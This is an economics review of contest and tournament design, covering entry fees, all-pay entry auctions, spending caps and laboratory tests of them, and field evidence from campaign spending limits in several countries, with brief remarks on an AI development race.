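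An entry fee lets the sponsor recover profit that a deadline leaves to the firms. Without a deadline, the firms in the example expect to spend everything they win. A deadline leaves them some profit because a firm can win with a mediocre innovation if its rival runs out of time. If each of two firms can make at most 60 draws, each makes about 24 on average and expects a profit of nearly 6. The sponsor can take back most of that profit through a fee without reducing either firm's research.

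Fullerton and colleagues, whose laboratory experiments broadly supported the theory, see an advantage for the government in having to control only the number of firms and the length of the tournament, not each firm's effort. They cite a 1992 Carnegie Commission estimate that regulatory oversight cost the US Defense Department about 40 percent of its acquisition budget. A regulator that wanted less spending would have the same advantage, since it is easier to count entrants than to measure effort.

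### Why two firms are often enough

In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1996) extended the theory to firms with different research costs. In their model, each firm's draws are all as likely to be the best as any other firm's, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total research, which makes the tournament a lottery contest.

With m active firms and a prize of P, total research is P(m−1)/C, where C is the sum of the firms' unit costs. A firm with unit cost c expects a profit of P[1 − c(m−1)/C]² before any fee or fixed cost. In the example below, a sponsor wants 60 units of research and charges every entrant the same fee.

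| To obtain 60 units of research | Two firms with unit costs of 1 | The same two and a third with a unit cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize needed | 120 | 105 |
| Firms' total research cost | 60 | 64.3 |
| Highest fee that every entrant would pay | 30 | 2.1 |
| Sponsor's cost, after fees | 60 | 98.6 |

The third firm makes the tournament more competitive, so the sponsor can offer a smaller prize. But the fee has to be low enough for the third firm to pay, which lets the other two keep most of their profits. Even if the third firm were as efficient as the others, the sponsor would still have to cover a third set of fixed costs and would get no extra research.

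Fullerton and McAfee proved that a sponsor can get a given amount of research most cheaply by admitting two firms whenever the last entrant's cost, relative to the average for all entrants, never falls as the sponsor admits more firms. A regulator who wanted as little research as possible would admit only one firm.

A posted entry fee may not attract the two best firms. A firm that expects two others to enter may stay out even though it is more efficient than one of them, because it would have to compete against both. Fullerton and McAfee's formulas imply that the firm left out could have costs up to a third lower than an entrant's.

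### How an ordinary auction can fail

Auctioning the two places may not solve the problem. Suppose the two highest bidders get in and each pays the third-highest bid. Each firm then bids the profit it would expect if it only just got in, because its bid affects whether it gets in only in that case. A firm that only just gets in is the weaker of the two entrants, so an efficient firm bases its bid on facing an even more efficient rival.

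The two effects can cancel out. Suppose the prize is 180 and firms' unit costs are spread evenly from zero up to a maximum. A firm that only just gets in faces a rival whose cost is between zero and its own, so the range is 0 to 2 for a firm with a cost of 2 and 0 to 1 for a firm with a cost of 1. Profit depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so both firms expect the same profit. Every firm would bid about 20.5, and the bids could not be used to identify the best firms.

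If costs are instead spread evenly from 1 to 3, the auction selects the lowest-cost firms. The most efficient firm can't face a much cheaper rival, so it bids 45, while the least efficient bids about 28.5. Let H(c) be the share of firms with costs below c, and h(c) its density. Fullerton and McAfee showed that the auction selects the lowest-cost firms if c·h(c)/H(c) falls as c rises, but otherwise may not. A sponsor is unlikely to know the distribution of costs well enough to check this condition.

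The problem is worse when firms start with innovations of different quality. If no further research is possible, a firm that only just gets in has the worst innovation among the entrants and is sure to lose, so it would bid nothing. But if every firm bid nothing, any of them could secure a place with a tiny bid, so this can't be an equilibrium either.

Allowing more research doesn't solve the problem, because a good enough starting innovation discourages every firm from doing more. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth ten times the cost of a unit of research. If the leader's innovation already beats about 70 percent of possible research results, the leader does no more research. If it beats about 90 percent, its rival gives up too. If a firm with an innovation that good only just won a place, its rival's would be even better, so again it would bid nothing for entry.

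### Making every bidder pay

Fullerton and McAfee solve this by making the entry auction an all-pay auction, in which every firm pays its bid whether or not it gets a place. Before the tournament starts, the sponsor pays a fixed sum, K, to each firm that gets in.

In an ordinary auction, each firm's bid reflects what a place would be worth to it if it only just got in, and this value may not rise with the firm's quality. In an all-pay auction, a higher bid gives a firm a better chance of a place. Better firms are willing to pay for a better chance as long as a place is worth something even to a firm that only just gets in, which K guarantees. When costs are spread evenly from zero, each firm bids its chance of admission multiplied by 20.5 + K. The best firm is certain of a place and bids the full amount, while the worst bids nothing. The all-pay auction therefore ranks the firms correctly,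 whereas in the ordinary auction they would all have bid the same.

The extra payments cost the sponsor nothing on average, because firms raise their bids by as much as they expect to receive. In the example, a sponsor with two places collects about 41 plus 2K and pays out 2K plus a prize of 180, for a net cost of about 139. Fullerton and McAfee proved that the sponsor's expected cost never depends on K, and that it equals the cost of an ordinary auction wherever that auction works. Unlike effort in the tournament, losing bids aren't wasted, because they go to the sponsor. But firms must be willing to pay for places they may not get, and Fullerton and McAfee assume that all firms are risk-neutral.

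Bids for places could also affect the contest that follows. If rivals can infer a firm's ability from its bid, the firm might bid high to intimidate them. Giebe (2014), in *Innovation contests with entry auction*, studies innovators who have private information about their abilities. An entry auction selects a fixed number of them, and Giebe compares two ways of rewarding those selected: a fixed prize and a first-price auction for the finished innovation. Both methods lead to the same innovations if ability is a perfect substitute for effort. In the 2010 version, *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction*, firms have no reason to signal through their bids, because each firm's strategy in the contest doesn't depend on its rivals' private information.

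### Innovators who go around the contest

A sponsor may be able to keep a firm out of a tournament but not stop it from doing research. In the 1860s, an American firm offered $10,000 for a substitute for the ivory in billiard balls. The offer encouraged John Wesley Hyatt to work on the problem, and he developed celluloid. He patented it instead of claiming the prize, and licensed it for products including film and dental plates.

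*Prizes and Lemons* (Ding and Wolfstetter, 2009) models a sponsor that can't commit to never dealing with innovators outside the contest. Without an entry fee, the prize only has to be large enough to make a firm submit an innovation it already has. With a fee, the firm must also be willing to pay in advance for the right to submit. Charging for entry can therefore make it more expensive for the sponsor to keep firms inside the contest.

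### When fewer places mean more effort

Limiting the number of contestants can also increase spending, depending on whom the organizer admits. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an organizer who can rank registrants by ability, for example from their past results, and admits only the best. Each contestant's exact ability is private, and the highest effort wins. The winner's expected effort is greatest if the organizer admits only two contestants and gives the winner the whole prize.

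When many contestants register, this shortlist of two also produces more total effort than an open contest with a single prize, because each of the two knows that its rival must be strong as well. If the organizer wants only to maximize total effort and can divide the prize, the best shortlist is longer, up to about 32 percent of a large field. All but one of those admitted then receive equal prizes.

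Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests*, reach the opposite conclusion, that every contestant works hardest when the organizer admits everyone. The two papers differ in how they calculate what an admitted contestant should believe about its rivals, and a small example suggests that Sun and colleagues are mistaken. Suppose three contestants register for two places, and one of them has an ability exactly in the middle of the range. Each of the other two is equally likely to be stronger or weaker, which gives four equally likely combinations. The middle contestant is admitted in the three combinations where at least one of the others is weaker, but faces a weaker rival only in the one where both are. An admitted contestant of middle ability therefore has a one in three chance of facing a weaker rival, but Sun and colleagues' formula gives one in five. Their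 conclusion depends on that formula, so Liu and colleagues' result looks more reliable.

### Fees that go into the prize

A fee can also raise effort if the organizer adds the money to the prize, as in a poker tournament. In the lottery contest with valuations of 180 and 60, a fee of 5 that the organizer keeps drives out the weaker contestant and ends almost all spending. If the winner receives both fees, the prize is worth 190 to the stronger contestant and 70 to the weaker one. The weaker contestant then expects to gain slightly more than the fee, so it enters, and total effort rises from 45 to about 51. In the all-pay auction with known valuations, the weaker contestant would still stay out because it expects no profit from competing, even for the larger prize.

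*Enhancing Effort Supply with Prize‐Augmenting Entry Fees* (Hammond, Liu and colleagues, 2019) analyzes entry fees that are added to the prize in an all-pay auction with privately known abilities. Fewer contestants enter, but those who do can put in more effort. The fee that maximizes expected total effort is above zero but finite.

Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 180, and neither knows whether the other has entered. Each one's ability, a, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit of effort costs 1/a. Without a fee, expected total effort is 60. A fee of 60 that the organizer keeps deters contestants with abilities below one third and reduces total effort to about 44. If the organizer instead adds the fees to the prize, only those with abilities below one quarter are deterred, and total effort rises to about 84. It peaks at about 91 with a fee of roughly 140.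 Higher fees reduce effort because the larger prize no longer makes up for the contestants they keep out.

Even equal contestants can respond in this way. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) considers online contests in which people have the same ability but must give something up to take part, such as the time it takes to understand the task. Charging a small entry fee and giving the money to the winner can improve the best contribution compared with free entry. Subsidizing entry does not improve the best contribution, although it may improve the average one. How the fees are used may therefore matter as much as their size to a regulator trying to limit spending.

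### Places in the AI race

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to auction a limited number of licenses to train frontier AI models. If a government sold such licenses, the theory suggests that a flat charge would not reduce the computing power each holder used, unless it changed how many rivals that holder faced. Selling two licenses to the two most capable developers could even intensify the race between them.

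A government that mainly wanted revenue might also have little reason to admit fewer contestants as prizes grew. In *Optimal Price of Entry into a Competition* (2021), a profit-maximizing firm controls entry to a contest with many potential entrants. When each prize becomes more valuable, the firm charges more for entry but admits the same number of contestants.

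## Laboratory tests of caps and entry charges

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the contestants' valuations and the rules, then see whether people behave as the theory predicts. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested rigid caps in an all-pay auction with the running example's valuations of 180 and 60. In theory, a cap of 29 should have raised total spending by 45 percent, but it left spending unchanged.

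The 240 participants were mostly undergraduates at the University of Bonn. Each played one of five versions of the contest 40 times, 20 as the stronger contestant and 20 as the weaker, against a randomly chosen opponent each time. They could bid any amount up to the cap in steps of 0.1. In the version with no effective cap, the limit was 200.

Each participant received 15 euros, plus their gains or minus their losses from four randomly chosen periods, converted at 60 units per euro. In a period that counted, winning was worth 3 euros to the stronger contestant and 1 euro to the weaker. Participants earned 17.58 euros on average.

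The table shows predictions first and results second. The results come from the last ten periods in each role, when participants had some experience. The observed chances of winning are inferred from the average bids and profits.

| Cap and tie-breaking rule | Stronger's average bid | Weaker's average bid | Total | Chance that the stronger wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective cap, fair coin | 30 / 33.3 | 10 / 12.4 | 40 / 45.7 | 83% / 78% |
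| 53, fair coin | 30 / 35.2 | 10 / 17.5 | 40 / 52.8 | 83% / 75% |
| 29, fair coin | 29 / 25.2 | 29 / 20.2 | 58 / 45.4 | 50% / 65% |
| 53, stronger wins one tie in six | 33.3 / 25.7 | 47 / 26.1 | 80.3 / 51.9 | 18% / 46% |
| 53, weaker wins every tie | 23.4 / 27.0 | 45.2 / 31.2 | 68.6 / 58.2 | 13% / 33% |

### Why the strict cap did not raise spending

The cap of 29 did encourage the weaker contestant, whose average bid rose from 12.4 to 20.2. But the stronger contestant's average bid fell from 33.3 to 25.2, although theory predicted a drop of only 1. Both changes were statistically significant.

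Theory predicted that the cap would raise total spending by 18. About 6 of that increase did not occur because participants already spent more than predicted without a cap. Stronger contestants often bid about 60, which almost guarantees the prize, instead of spreading their bids evenly below that amount. Such overbidding is common in contest experiments.

The rest disappeared because participants bid about 13 less than predicted under the cap. The predicted bid for everyone was the cap of 29, so mistakes could only reduce spending. Stronger contestants bid the cap 84 percent of the time and weaker ones 68 percent. Weaker contestants bid zero 22 percent of the time, which accounts for about half of the shortfall.

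Weaker contestants who bid zero gave up very little money. If both contestants bid the cap of 29, the weaker has an even chance of gaining 31 or losing 29, for an average profit of 1, or less than two euro cents. In the experiment, bidding 29 earned the weaker contestants more, 6.2 on average, because some stronger contestants bid below the cap. No other bid earned them more than 3.0 on average. A cautious person might still decline the gamble, and participants who described themselves as unwilling to take risks did tend to avoid bidding the cap. The experiment did not test a cap of 25, which would have raised the weaker contestant's predicted profit to 5 and so might have brought total spending closer to the predicted 50.

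The cap still reduced the stronger contestant's chance of winning, from 78 to 65 percent, which lowered the average value of the prize to its winner by about 16. The contestants were therefore worse off under the cap, although the stronger one lost much less than theory predicted. Its average profit fell from 107 to 91, compared with a predicted fall from 120 to 61.

### Limited steps of reasoning

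Caution can't explain why stronger contestants also bid zero. Given how their opponents actually behaved, zero earned them less than any other bid below the cap (or below 60 when there was no effective cap).

Llorente-Saguer and colleagues favor an explanation called the level-k model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 participant follows a simple rule, such as bidding at random. A level-1 participant makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 participant to level 1, and so on, though people rarely get past level 3.

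When the cap is 53 and the stronger contestant wins one tie in six, the best reply to random bids is to bid the cap, so level-1 participants in both roles bid 53. Matching a bid of 53 wins the stronger contestant 30 on average and the weaker one 50. Both amounts are less than the bid, so level-2 participants in both roles bid zero. In an equilibrium, both sides could not regularly bid zero.

The model is less convincing for the cap of 29. If level-0 participants bid at random, everyone at a higher level should bid the cap. The model produces bids at or near zero only if level-0 participants bid zero. Since researchers can choose what to assume about level 0, they can fit the model to many patterns after the fact. The model also doesn't explain why participants reacted to their previous opponent's bid, even though they faced a new opponent each period.

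### Favoring the weaker contestant in ties

With a cap of 53, tie-breaking rules that favored the weaker contestant raised that contestant's average bid, as Szech had predicted. They also lowered the stronger contestant's average bid, partly because more of the stronger contestants bid zero. Total spending was almost the same whether the stronger contestant won one tie in six or a fair coin decided ties, although Szech's theory predicted that the first rule would double it.

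Total spending was highest, at 58.2, when the weaker contestant won every tie. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues conclude that the caps of 53 did not raise spending significantly, but in their own appendix this total is significantly higher than the 45.7 spent without an effective cap (p = 0.006). This is one of ten such comparisons, and a strict correction for that number would leave the result just short of the usual 5 percent threshold. It is still the best evidence in the experiment that a cap can increase spending, but it comes from contests with a tie-breaking rule that openly favored one side.

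The cap of 53, with ties broken by a fair coin, should have made no difference. Participants spent about 65 in the first ten periods of each role and 53 in the last ten, so inexperience probably explains some of the excess over the predicted 40. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech wrote in their 2016 working paper, *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants*, that caps "can also improve revenue", but in the published abstract they call the effect on revenue "muted".

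### Earlier experiments with budget limits

Rapoport and Amaldoss published experiments in 2000 and 2004 on all-pay auctions in which participants had limited budgets. A budget limit works like a cap, but Llorente-Saguer and colleagues note that these experiments did not treat it as a way to change total spending. Participants also had to choose from a few widely spaced bids.

Dechenaux, Kovenock and Lugovskyy showed in a 2006 comment that all-pay auctions with bids restricted to fixed steps have asymmetric equilibria, which makes it harder to judge whether participants followed the theory. In an extreme case, two contestants value the prize at 60 and can bid only 0 or 30. Either bid gives a contestant an expected profit of 30 if the rival bids 0, and zero if the rival bids 30. Every combination of bids is therefore an equilibrium, and any total from 0 to 60 is consistent with the theory.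 Allowing bids in steps of 0.1, as in the Bonn experiment, reduces this problem.

### Entry fees

Duffy, Matros and Valencia (2022), in *Contests with entry fees*, tested fees in a lottery contest with 120 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. The prize was 100 points, worth $10, and participants competed in groups of two or three. Each faced six different fees, one per round, and chose whether to enter and how much to bid without knowing who else had entered. The experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round.

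The table gives predictions and results for the groups of two. Total effort is the average bid multiplied by the average number of entrants.

| Entry fee | Share who entered | Total effort | Total outlay, including fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 90% | 50 / 78 | 50 / 78 |
| 11 | 100% / 88% | 50 / 82 | 72 / 101 |
| 25 | 100% / 73% | 50 / 63 | 100 / 100 |
| 40 | 80% / 60% | 32 / 52 | 96 / 101 |
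| 70 | 40% / 50% | 8 / 39 | 64 / 109 |
| 110 | 0% / 19% | 0 / 20 | 0 / 61 |

A fee of 70 halved total effort but raised total outlay by 40 percent. In groups of three, it cut effort from 102 to 48 and raised outlay from 102 to 141. A regulator who wanted less effort could therefore consider the fee a success, although contestants paid more. The fee also created a risk that nobody would compete. If half of all contestants stay out, a quarter of pairs have no entrant.

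Fees reduced effort almost entirely by keeping people out. Those who entered bid about 40 points on average at most fee levels, although theory predicted that bids would fall sharply at the higher fees. Almost a fifth of participants in pairs paid 110 points to compete for a prize of 100. The experimenters gave everyone enough extra points each round to cover the fee, which may have made paying it feel less like a loss. A fee might more easily deter a firm that pays from its own funds.

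Duffy and colleagues also describe an experiment on whether to announce the number of entrants. The announcement did not affect total spending when staying out paid little, but raised it when staying out paid well. Publishing the list of entrants to make a fee more effective may therefore be risky, because contestants who learn they have a rival may spend more than theory predicts.

Hammond and colleagues used pairs of contestants to test their theory of entry fees that are added to the prize. According to Duffy and colleagues, Hammond's team compared no fee, the fee predicted to maximize effort and a fee three times as high. The middle option produced the most effort, as predicted. The two experiments show that an entry fee can raise or lower effort, but they used different kinds of contest, so they don't isolate the effect of adding the fee to the prize.

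### Research tournaments

Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's research tournament on 103 participants recruited from undergraduate classes at the University of New Mexico. Participants paid for random draws between 0 and 999, and the highest draw in each group won a prize. The experimenters varied the number of rivals, the maximum number of draws and the prize.

In four of the five versions, participants made slightly fewer draws than predicted. The exception was the long contest with many competitors. People differed widely in how long they kept drawing, and in a long contest the most persistent had time to more than make up for those who stopped early. This supports limiting both the number of contestants and the length of the contest to control spending, although the experiment did not charge participants to enter.

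*Using Auctions To Reward Tournament Winners* (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 2002) tested an auction held after the research was complete. Participants submitted bids that combined the quality of their innovation with a price, instead of competing for a fixed prize. This generally reduced what the sponsor paid the winner. The experiment does not show whether an auction for places in the contest would select the best contestants. Nobody appears to have tested Fullerton and McAfee's all-pay entry auction in a laboratory.

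### What small stakes can test

Experiments with students playing for a few dollars or euros can show whether a prediction depends on players calculating precisely. The Bonn contest met the conditions under which Che and Gale's theory predicts that a strict cap will raise total spending, but the cap did not raise it. A regulator should therefore not assume that a cap will increase spending just because a contest meets those conditions.

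These experiments are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be among companies. A lobbying firm has more at stake and can hire analysts, and better reasoning might bring its behavior closer to the theory. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, entrants who did well on a short reasoning test bid about 27 points less at a fee of 70 than with no fee, while the other entrants bid only about 2 points less. Experienced lobbyists might likewise respond to a strict cap as Che and Gale predicted. But companies rarely get to practice the same contest 40 times, which might keep their behavior further from the theory.

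None of these experiments included an effort tax or a soft cap, so they don't test the prediction that a tax leaves total outlay unchanged.

### An experiment on the AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of online recruits to act as rival technology companies. Of the 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental currency, and tied players split the prize.

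A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The versions of the experiment differed only in this maximum, and none included caps, taxes or fees.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Among players whose own previous choice was safe, the odds were about 1.9 times as high. In the type of statistical model originally planned, which allows for lasting differences between pairs,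 the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one of the main models and not significant in another, and it appeared only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. But they acknowledge that their experiment held that pressure constant, so it can't show what would happen if a common rule reduced it. They suggest testing coordinated slowdowns, monitoring and liability.

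## Campaign spending limits as field evidence

Elections are the best-studied real contests with caps, and their stakes are far higher than the few euros offered in laboratory experiments. More than half of the world's democracies limit candidates' spending, and many require candidates to publish what they spend. Where the limit varies by place, researchers can compare many similar contests under different limits. Studies in Brazil, Britain and Canada found that lower limits bring in more candidates and make races more competitive. None found that a lower limit raises total spending, but their methods could easily miss such a rise.

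In an election, a limit on candidate spending caps the contestants' effort. Under a limit on donor contributions, a candidate can still spend any amount by finding more donors, so that limit works more like a tax on fundraising. Donors are the contestants only when they compete with one another for a politician's favor, as in Che and Gale's model.

### Brazil's mayoral elections

After a corruption scandal, Brazil limited spending in its 2016 mayoral elections. The limit in each municipality was R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70 percent of the most that any candidate there had spent in 2012, whichever was higher. The 70 percent rule applied where the top spender in 2012 had spent more than R$142,857. An inflation adjustment then raised the flat limit by 8 percent and the other limits by 34 percent. As a result, the limit was R$108,039 in municipalities just below the R$142,857 cutoff and about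 R$133,700 in those just above it.

In *Money and Politics*, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017) compared the municipalities on either side of the cutoff. Nobody could have foreseen the rule in 2012, so the two groups should have been alike except for the limit. Of the 18 characteristics they checked, only population differed noticeably, and they adjusted for it.

The lower limit reduced the top candidate's spending from about R$95,000 to R$85,000, and average spending per candidate fell by roughly a tenth. But 9 percent more candidates ran, so total spending was only about 4 percent lower, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero.

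The extra candidates won a meaningful share of the vote. Avis and colleagues measured this with the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. It equals the actual number of candidates if they all get the same share, and 1 if one candidate gets every vote. The lower limit raised the effective number by 0.14. Under the lower limit, the average candidate was also 40 percent less wealthy, and the re-election rate was 11 percentage points lower. *Money and Politics* (2022), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern for candidate numbers, wealth and re-election.

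Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations in 2015, which might also have hurt incumbents, but the ban applied on both sides of the line, so it can't explain the difference between the two sides. In their online appendix, Avis and colleagues also split incumbents by how much they had relied on corporate donations in 2012. The lower limit reduced re-election by about 13 points among those who had relied most on corporate donors and 18 points among the rest.

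Avis and colleagues explain the results with a lottery contest in which candidates differ in how effectively they spend money (a) and how hard they find it to raise (c). A candidate enters only if a/c is greater than the combined campaign input of everyone in the race. Lowering the spending limit reduces this combined input by restricting the biggest spenders, so running becomes worthwhile for some candidates who would otherwise have stayed out.

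After fitting this model to the data, they simulated other limits. Cutting the limit from R$100,000 to R$50,000 lowers the average incumbent's vote share by 6 percentage points, and half of that loss comes from new candidates entering. A limit of R$25,000 lowers it by 14 points, and new candidates account for 57 percent of the loss. Studying only the candidates who already compete would therefore miss much of a limit's effect.

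### British constituencies since 1885

Britain introduced campaign spending limits in 1883, after an expensive and corrupt general election. Fouirnaies (2016), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, collected the spending returns of more than 58,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2010.

A formula set each constituency's spending limit based on its number of voters and whether it was a rural county or an urban borough. Parliament changed the formula's coefficients twelve times. Three major reforms cut the limits more in counties than in boroughs, and Fouirnaies compares how elections changed in the two kinds of constituency. A different party introduced each reform, so they are less likely to have all served one party's interests.

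Members of Parliament justified the cuts by pointing to better rural transport and communications. These improvements could on their own have changed competition in the counties. The results hold up when Fouirnaies allows counties and boroughs to follow different long-run trends, but those trends wouldn't account for a sudden change that coincided with a reform.

Each £1 cut in the limit reduced total spending in a constituency by about 70p. The other estimates are for a change of £100,000 in 2018 prices, which is more than the average limit of £38,000. Scaled down, they imply that a £10,000 cut would add about 0.04 candidates, raise the effective number of candidates by about 0.03, and lower the incumbent's vote share by about 1.5 percentage points.

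The effect on incumbents may be smaller than the larger figure suggests. Fouirnaies also followed individual candidates before and after they won a seat. Holding the seat added about 2.5 percentage points to their vote share on average, and this advantage shrank by only about 0.2 points for each £10,000 cut in the limit. Much of the larger figure may therefore reflect the quality of candidates who win and keep seats rather than a benefit of holding office.

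Few British candidates now spend close to the limit. According to CEPR, a network of economists, average spending fell from 75 percent of the legal maximum in 1885–1911 to about a third in recent years. The British estimates are probably better evidence of the effect of limits in the past than of what a small change would do today.

### Canada and France

In *Campaign spending limits, incumbent spending, and election outcomes*, Milligan and Rekkas (2008) studied Canadian federal elections, where the spending limit also varies between districts. They found that the limit constrained mostly incumbents. Lower limits were associated with closer races, more candidates and higher turnout.

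*Political Campaign Spending Limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2010) reports that Milligan and Rekkas found no meaningful effect of spending limits on any candidate's chance of winning, though a race can become closer without changing the winner. It also cites an earlier study of 95 Ontario constituencies in the 1979 election, in which Palda and Palda found that candidates spent $0.58 less for each $1 cut in the limit.

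In French local elections, candidates face a spending limit only in districts with more than 9,000 inhabitants. This gives researchers a rare chance to compare races with and without a limit, but candidates above the threshold can also have their expenses reimbursed from public funds. In *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes*, Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022) found that the two rules together made departmental elections more competitive. Incumbents were less likely to run again, and those who did run received fewer votes.

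Broberg and colleagues attribute these effects to the reimbursement, not the limit. Reimbursement lowers the cost of effort, so it is closer to a subsidy than to a cap. They found no such effects in municipal elections, where candidates already spend more and seats go to party lists in proportion to votes. A reformer looking only at the departmental results could easily attribute the reimbursement's effects to the spending limit.

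### Looking for a rise in total spending

| Effect of a lower limit | Brazil | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Total about 4% lower, not statistically significant | Total about 70p lower per £1 | Candidate's spending $0.58 lower per $1 |
| Number of candidates | 9% more | About 0.04 more per £10,000 | More |
| Competition | Votes less concentrated | Votes less concentrated | Closer races |
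| Incumbents | Re-election rate 11 points lower | Vote share about 1.5 points lower per £10,000 | No meaningful change in the chance of winning |

These studies compare lower limits with higher ones, while Che and Gale's warning is about imposing a limit where there was none. In the running example, total spending is 40 without a cap, 58 under a cap of 29, and 50 under a cap of 25. A researcher who compared only the two caps would correctly report that the tighter one reduces spending, but would miss that both had increased it.

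Comparing two caps would reveal the perverse effect only if the point where spending jumps, 30 in this example, lay between them. Britain provides a better test because its limits ranged from about £11,000 to more than £400,000. Total spending there rises steadily with the limit. But this is an average over thousands of races, and the jump would come at a different limit in each, so the average could hide the perverse effect in a few lopsided races.

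Evidence on introducing a limit is harder to interpret. Pastine and Pastine cite a study of elections for US state governors from 1978 to 1997, in which voluntary limits combined with public funding reduced both candidates' spending. CEPR reports that British campaign spending fell from as much as 20,000 average adult incomes in the nineteenth century to about 500 in recent years, and names the introduction and tightening of limits as a main cause. But the 1883 law also outlawed several forms of bribery, and campaigning has changed a great deal since then.

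Elections may also leave too much to chance for the perverse effect to arise. Avis and colleagues estimate that a challenger in Brazil who spends 1 percent more increases their vote share by 0.74 percent, for example from 30 percent to about 30.2 percent. Slightly outspending a rival therefore brings only a slight gain, as in a lottery contest.

Unlike Fang's model, theirs allows a lower limit to raise total spending, because candidates differ in how many votes their money buys. If the most effective candidate spends slightly less, a less effective rival may increase spending by more than that reduction. With two candidates, the formulas imply that a barely binding limit can raise total spending only if the bigger spender's money is more than twice as effective as the rival's. In Brazil, the candidates who found it easiest to raise money tended to be less effective at spending it, so the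 conditions for a rise were probably uncommon.

### When a limit protects the incumbent

Supporters of spending limits argue that incumbents raise money more easily. Opponents reply that challengers need to spend more because voters already know the incumbent. Pastine and Pastine's model includes both differences and also allows the same spending to win more votes for a challenger.

The incumbent starts with a score advantage of A. Each unit of spending adds h₁ to the incumbent's score or h₂ to the challenger's, and the candidate with the higher score always wins. If both spend the limit, k, the incumbent scores A + h₁k and the challenger scores h₂k. In that case, the challenger wins only if h₂ is greater than h₁ and k is greater than A/(h₂ − h₁).

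If the challenger's money is no more effective than the incumbent's, any binding limit helps the incumbent, however small the incumbent's initial advantage. The limit holds back only the challenger, who has to outspend the incumbent, just as a limit on lobbying holds back only the lobbyist the politician doesn't favor. This is true no matter how much more easily the incumbent can raise money.

A moderate limit can help a challenger whose spending is more effective than the incumbent's. In the earlier example, the incumbent starts with an advantage of 10 and each unit the challenger spends counts for 1.5. Suppose also that the challenger finds it harder to raise money, so the incumbent would pay up to 180 to win and the challenger only up to 60. The table uses Pastine and Pastine's formulas.

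| Spending limit | Total expected spending | Chance that the incumbent wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75% |
| Just below 80 | almost 84 | 20% |
| 50 | 49 | 8% |
| 30 | 30 | 3% |
| 15 | 11 | 99% |

Without a limit, the incumbent can secure the seat by spending just over 80, which beats the highest score the challenger can afford, 90. A limit just below 80 removes that option. The challenger can secure the seat instead, and campaigns much harder. Once the limit falls below 20, the challenger can no longer make up for the incumbent's initial advantage, and the incumbent becomes the favorite again.

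Real elections are unlikely to swing this sharply, because the candidate with the higher score does not always win. Pastine and Pastine themselves doubt that a challenger would become the favorite if extra spending helped only by making the challenger's name better known. Once voters know both names, each candidate's money should be equally effective. They find the prediction more plausible if changing voters' minds about an incumbent is harder than making a first impression.

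In Brazil and Britain, lower spending limits hurt incumbents, as moderate limits do in Pastine and Pastine's model. But the model's explanation fits Brazil poorly. Avis and colleagues estimate that incumbents there tend to spend money more effectively than challengers, and the model predicts that a limit would then help any incumbent with an initial advantage. Brazilian incumbents may not have that advantage, since fewer than half of those who ran again in 2016 won.

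In Brazil, candidates' spending clustered at the R$108,039 limit, which also favors the lottery model. In a lottery contest, candidates who wanted to spend more than the law allowed would spend exactly the limit. Pastine and Pastine predict, as in their lobbying model, that few candidates will do so.

Canada fits Pastine and Pastine's prediction better. In the 1997 and 2000 elections, 89 percent of candidates and 66 percent of incumbents spent less than 90 percent of the limit. Pastine and Pastine suggest that limits had no overall effect on who won because they helped incumbents in some races and challengers in others. These spending figures could also mean that the limits had little effect on most candidates.

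None of these studies found that very strict limits protect incumbents. The simulations for Brazil can't test this, because candidates in that model who spend nothing get no votes, so no candidate has an advantage that doesn't depend on spending. Very strict limits may be most likely to protect incumbents where they are already well known. In elections to the US House of Representatives from 1964 to 2008, an average of 93 percent of incumbents who sought re-election won.

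### Limits on donors

In the 1970s, the United States capped donations to federal candidates at $1,000 per election from an individual and $5,000 from a political action committee (PAC), an organization that collects money for campaigns. Congress also tried to limit candidates' spending, but the Supreme Court struck down those limits in 1976. Over the next 16 years, spending on congressional campaigns doubled, adjusted for inflation.

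This looks like the rise that Che and Gale predicted, but they warn against treating it as proof. Other things changed over the same period, and spending might have grown even faster without the limits. Donors could also get around the limits by giving "soft money" to parties instead of candidates. Che and Gale point to separate research showing that close races attract more contributions. That would support their explanation if contribution limits make races closer, but the growth in spending does not establish that they do.

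Contribution limits can also increase the number of donors. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, by Drazen, Limão and Stratmann, models an interest group bargaining with a politician over how much to pay for a favor. A moderate limit strengthens the group's bargaining position because the group can't legally pay more, so it keeps more of the favor's value. This makes lobbying more profitable, so more groups form and total contributions may rise.

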